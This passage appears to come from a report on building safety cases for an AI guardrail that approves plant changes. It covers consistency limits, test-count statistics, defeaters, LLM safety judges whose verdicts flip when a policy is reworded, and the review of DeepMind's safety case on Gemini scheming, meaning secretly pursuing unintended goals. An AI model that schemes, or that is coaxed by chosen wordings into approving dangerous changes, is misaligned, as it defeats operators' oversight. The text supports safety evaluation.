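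In another task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Because invented names recurred across runs, repeating the question would not have revealed the problem, but a short program could have done so by comparing the names with the table. The plant guardrail could similarly check that every valve and sensor mentioned in the model's reasoning exists.

Changing the prompt can expose some stable errors. Gemini gave stable results for each of two prompts that differed slightly in their emphasis on significance and effect size, but the lists from the two prompts overlapped by only 8%. Riasat notes that the change in emphasis may justify part of the difference. Claude's two lists were identical, so this test would not have revealed any errors in them. The study covers only one dataset, but it is enough to show that agreement across runs, or even across prompts, cannot replace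 testing on cases with known answers.

### Measuring again after every update

An update that makes a model more accurate can make it less consistent. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55% to 86%, but also raised the median inconsistency on negations from 0.237 to 0.331. Inconsistency on chains of comparisons, which the training did not cover, rose from 0.004 to 0.020. A supplier who reported only the gain in accuracy would not warn the plant's operator that the model had become less consistent.

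The operator therefore has to repeat the consistency test after each update and after any change to the prompt, which can matter as much as an update. The operator also has to recalculate the threshold for abstaining, because its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to set it.

Watching the system in use reveals a change more slowly. Suppose the guardrail normally refers 15% of changes to a person, and an unannounced update raises this to 20%. At 27 decisions a day, collecting the roughly 500 needed to distinguish the rise clearly from chance would take nearly three weeks. An update that made the model more confident could instead lower the referral rate, which might look like an improvement. A fixed set of test questions, run every day, could reveal either change much sooner. Where the supplier allows it, the operator can keep the old version in service until the new one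 has passed the test.

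## Arguing for the limit in a safety case

The plant's operator now has a limit on inconsistency, several ways to meet it and a plan for checking it after updates. The plant's management and regulator still need a reason to believe that these make the guardrail safe enough to use. Engineers give such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and AI developers have recently begun to write them too.

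### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, such as "the guardrail blocks every change with more than a 5% probability of harm". Evidence is something that establishes a trustworthy fact, such as a test record. An argument connects the two, and here it would have to explain why results on test changes should hold for the changes operators actually propose.

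A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false. An example would be a record of the guardrail allowing a very dangerous change. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For instance, if the developer had trained the model on the test changes, the guardrail might still work, but the test would no longer be evidence that it does.

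In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built a method around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. The method limits arguments to five kinds of building block. One kind splits a claim into smaller ones and needs a side claim explaining why the smaller claims are together enough to establish it. The reasoning should be deductive as far as possible, so that the top claim must be true if all the lowest ones are. The people who write the case must also look for defeaters and record how they dealt with each.

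An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). The developer can refute the defeater, or change the system or the argument. Otherwise someone has to assess the remaining risk and explicitly accept it.

### A model argument for the guardrail

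Suppose the operator wants to support the top claim that, in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 decisions, inconsistency in the guardrail's probabilities will cause a loss of no more than 0.1 units. With 10,000 changes a year, about one decision a year could lose more than that, up to a maximum of 99 units. Four smaller claims would support the top claim.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
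|---|---|---|
| The limit follows from the risk target | The derivation, with a record of who chose each loss and why | The model's lowest-level answers may be wrong, even if everything above them is consistent |
| Measured inconsistency is below the limit | Results on questions kept from the developer, with a guard band | A low average can hide individual cases far above the limit |
| The tests cover the questions met in use | A random sample of real proposals, in the wordings that people used | Someone may choose a question or wording because it gets a dangerous change approved |
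| The result stays valid after changes | A fixed set of questions run daily, and a list of changes that require new tests | The supplier may replace the model without telling the operator |

The defeater for the first claim is serious because no consistency test can rule it out. The derivation starts from the decision and sets a limit for each level of questions below it, much as Pai does for images of No Entry signs, but it caps the loss only if the answers at the lowest level are correct. The operator can respond by adding a claim about error, supported by cases with known answers. Without that claim, the safety case covers only the loss from inconsistency.

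To support the second claim, the operator has to count how often individual cases exceed the limit. The claim is probably false for the original design, since the average gaps in the best current models are at least ten times its test limit. It is more plausible for the design with five levels, referral to a person and a cap on harm. But GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap is so close to that design's limit that there is almost no room for a guard band.

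The third claim requires tests of the exact set-up in use, including the prompt and the answer format. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o with eight reasonable set-ups to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. Accuracy was between 68.2% and 70.3% in every set-up, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different set-ups. A rule that sent low-scoring answers to a person would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. Part of this range may come from how the software extracted the scores, but an operator who changed the answer format could see similar variation.

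Testing a random sample of questions cannot rule out the defeater that someone may choose a question's wording to get a change approved, even if the sample closely matches normal use. The operator can reduce the opportunity to choose wordings by having software write the questions from a fixed template, and can pay testers to search for wordings that get dangerous changes approved.

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases do not fit AI partly because they assume a system stays the same after approval, while an AI system can change outside its owner's control. The operator can write the model version, prompt and threshold into the fourth claim, so that the case lapses when any of them changes. If the supplier does not announce a change, the operator may detect it through the daily questions, and the run-time checks offer some protection until then.

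### How many tests a low rate requires

The top claim allows one case in 10,000 to exceed the limit. If the true share is p, the probability that N independent tests all stay within the limit is (1 − p)ᴺ. Testers who want at most a 5% chance of approving a guardrail with that rate therefore need

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, N has to be about 3/p, so N tests without an exceedance support a rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and calculates that supporting a rate below 1% requires 299 such tests. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000.

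The plant would take three years to make that many real decisions, so most of the tests would have to use past or invented changes. Each test also has to measure one case precisely. In the earlier example, reducing the uncertainty of one answer to 0.00001 took 10,000 repetitions, so 30,000 tests at that precision would need 300 million answers even if each test involved only one question. Testing against a looser limit would take far fewer answers, which is another reason to redesign the system before trying to prove that it is consistent.

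A single exceedance makes the target harder to reach. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI judges, uses an exact method that covers this case by finding the highest failure rate at which there is still at least a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One exceedance in 30,000 tests gives an upper limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which misses the target. Testers who want to allow for one exceedance need about 47,000 tests and must set that number in advance. If they kept testing until the figure met the target, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

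Both methods assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the operator took 300 changes and worded each in 100 ways, the 30,000 results would not be independent, because an unusual change could fail in all its wordings.

Clean results are also weaker evidence when failures are rare. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that the guardrail exceeds its limit in 1% of cases or in 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean tests would lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same tests would lower that probability only to about 44%.

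None of this constrains what an adversary can do. Suppose the guardrail exceeds its limit on one question in 100,000. Then 30,000 random tests would have a 74% chance of missing every such question, but an adversary who found one could use it repeatedly.

Deliberate searches can provide stronger evidence than random tests. Kaur gives an illustrative search that finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Matching that would take about 4,400 random tests without a failure when the two possible failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But the operator has to know how often the search finds a failure in both kinds of system. If it also found one in 90% of safe systems, the result would provide no evidence. The operator could estimate these rates by trying the search on older models with known faults.

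### What published AI safety cases contain

Google DeepMind's public safety case on scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, has no equivalent of the plant's 0.1 units. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It also argued that its tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

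*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined the case with Assurance 2.0. They could not determine how good the evidence needed to be because DeepMind had set no quantitative targets for reducing risk and had not linked its tests to required levels of statistical confidence. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which began at losses of $1 billion or 100 deaths.

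The reviewers found a rebutting defeater for the argument about stealth in a 2024 incident, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers although nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

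The reviewers saw no internal documents, so DeepMind may have had targets that it did not publish. They could not tell whether the company used the case to decide on a release or wrote it as research. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. Bloomfield and Barrett were among the reviewers, so the review is not independent evidence that Assurance 2.0 is the right standard.

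AI developers often lack a risk target. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Many also argue that a model adds little risk compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. The plant could similarly argue that the guardrail adds little risk compared with the engineers who approved changes before. It would then not have to choose 0.1 units, but only if it had good records of the engineers' mistakes and their level of risk was acceptable.

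Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave suppliers and public bodies to make important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds.

Feakins and colleagues argued in 2026 that most AI safety cases begin too late, with tests of a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step among many. They want a case to record hazards, and the steps taken to reduce them, from the start of development until the system is retired. They also say that deriving specific safety requirements is one of the greatest difficulties, because AI has no established standards to derive them from. On this view, the plant's case should include the decisions to use fewer levels and to install an independent shutdown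 system, since these did more than testing to make the limit achievable.

Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates and software that updates the safety case as test results arrive. Automatic updating would suit the plant's fourth claim, because the software could mark the claim as unsupported as soon as a daily test failed. It would be less useful for the first claim, which depends on people agreeing about acceptable losses.

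### A consistency limit for AI safety judges

No published safety case appears to set a limit on how inconsistent a model's probabilities may be. The closest published test is of language models that judge whether another AI system acted safely. The judge reads a written policy and a record of the system's actions, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the policy without changing its meaning and counted how often the verdict changed. Three people checked that the rewrites preserved details such as the exceptions and the burden of proof.

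Some verdicts change even when the policy stays the same, so Weng and colleagues subtract those:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on repetition.

A judge passes if this is at most ε for every equivalent rewrite. Before the experiment, they chose 5 percentage points as the level that would matter in practice. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column covers only the rewrites that moved the policy's exceptions to the front.

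| Judge | Changes on repetition | Excess flip rate, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flip rate, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Only Gemini is above 5 points on average, but three of the five judges are above 5 points when the exceptions are moved. Gemini's figures leave out answers the software could not read, and counting those as changed verdicts would raise its average to 26.6 points. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge, was no more affected by rewrites than by repetition.

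A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test, so Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". Like the limit on error at the plant, this second test guards against outputs that are consistent but uninformative.

Subtracting the changes on repetition makes sense if the system will average many answers, but not if it acts on the first one. Claude Haiku was more sensitive to rewrites than GPT-5.4-mini, yet its verdicts changed less often in total (4.3% compared with 7.9%). The wording of the original policy matters too. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four smaller judges under one policy and the largest under another, so a result for one policy may not hold for another.

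The limit of 5 points is a convention, and a flip rate alone cannot show how much loss the flips cause. At the plant, 5% would be 500 changes a year. If the guardrail wrongly allowed 500 changes that each had a 1.1% probability of harm, the loss would be 50 units. At 3% each, it would be 1,000. The operator needs the probabilities as well as the verdicts to turn a flip rate into a limit on loss.

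### The safety argument for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues give a more mathematical argument for Scientist AI, the proposed predictor with its own guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α.

A limit on each answer does not by itself limit the total increase in risk. If α is 0.1 and an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 1.1%, the log-odds would rise by 0.096, so the guardrail would release the answer. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by that much would bring the probability to about 2.6%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole period of use. They suggest that a developer could divide this allowance among the answers, much as the plant divides its allowance among levels, but leave the details to future work.

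They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed the second threshold, compared with never answering. Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a band. After training, the share in every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the share across all bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

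The difficult part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each user. If each misjudgement independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, although the theorem does not require that. A predictor that underestimated the risk of one common type of message could make thousands of these errors because of that one flaw.

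They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing should push it towards dangerous answers. We cannot calculate C or R directly. Testers could show that R is not small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

The argument also doesn't cover adversarial questions or harm from honest mistakes, which a predictor may make because it had too little data or computing power. At the plant, a single honest mistake could cause an accident, because one underestimate can let a harmful change through. Even if Bengio and colleagues' conditions held, the operator would need limits on inconsistency and error.

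### The dispute over numbers

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One adds up the doubts about each part of the argument, as Adams's bound does for chains of deductions. The other multiplies the probabilities that each part is right, which assumes the parts are independent. With seven parts, both methods required about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion. The researchers expect such figures to be very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future.

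The plant's four claims lead to the same problem. If the operator were 90% confident in each, the first method would guarantee only 60% confidence in the top claim, and the second would give 66%.

These methods can also score a thorough case lower than a superficial one, because adding any claim that isn't certain lowers the result. Assurance 2.0 allows people to adjust the figures by hand, but Barrett and colleagues consider this subjective. They suggest getting the initial probabilities from a panel of language models. If the plant did this, its safety case would rely on AI-supplied probabilities, the kind of numbers whose consistency the case is meant to establish.

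A different approach is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 3|4 means that the case's authors have resolved three of the four defeaters they found. The notation avoids invented probabilities but treats all defeaters alike. For the plant, the unresolved defeater in 3|4 could be a minor doubt about the guard band, or it could be that nobody had tested whether the probabilities were correct.

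Critics of numerical confidence estimates have good reasons for caution. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and note that engineers in other industries also accept qualitative arguments. Even the reviewers who criticised DeepMind for having no numerical targets described the strength of its evidence in words, because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective.

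But without numbers, a developer can call almost any test result good enough. A target fixed in advance prevents this, and the developer can use Kaur's formulas to check before testing begins whether the planned tests could meet it. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case, even when the final figure is not credible.

Separating numbers about the system from numbers about the argument removes much of the disagreement. The limit of 0.0001 and the rate of one exceedance in 10,000 describe the guardrail, and tests can show them to be wrong. A 95% probability that the whole safety case is right describes the judgement of the people who wrote it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that a case meant to establish a probability state it in its claims and argue for it directly, and a limit on inconsistency fits this advice well.

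For the same reason, the 95% in the 3/N rule needs to be labelled as covering only sampling error. If the operator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the test questions do not represent real use, 30,000 clean results cannot justify 95% confidence in the top claim. A decision-maker would learn more from the test result and a plain account of that doubt than from one figure combining them.
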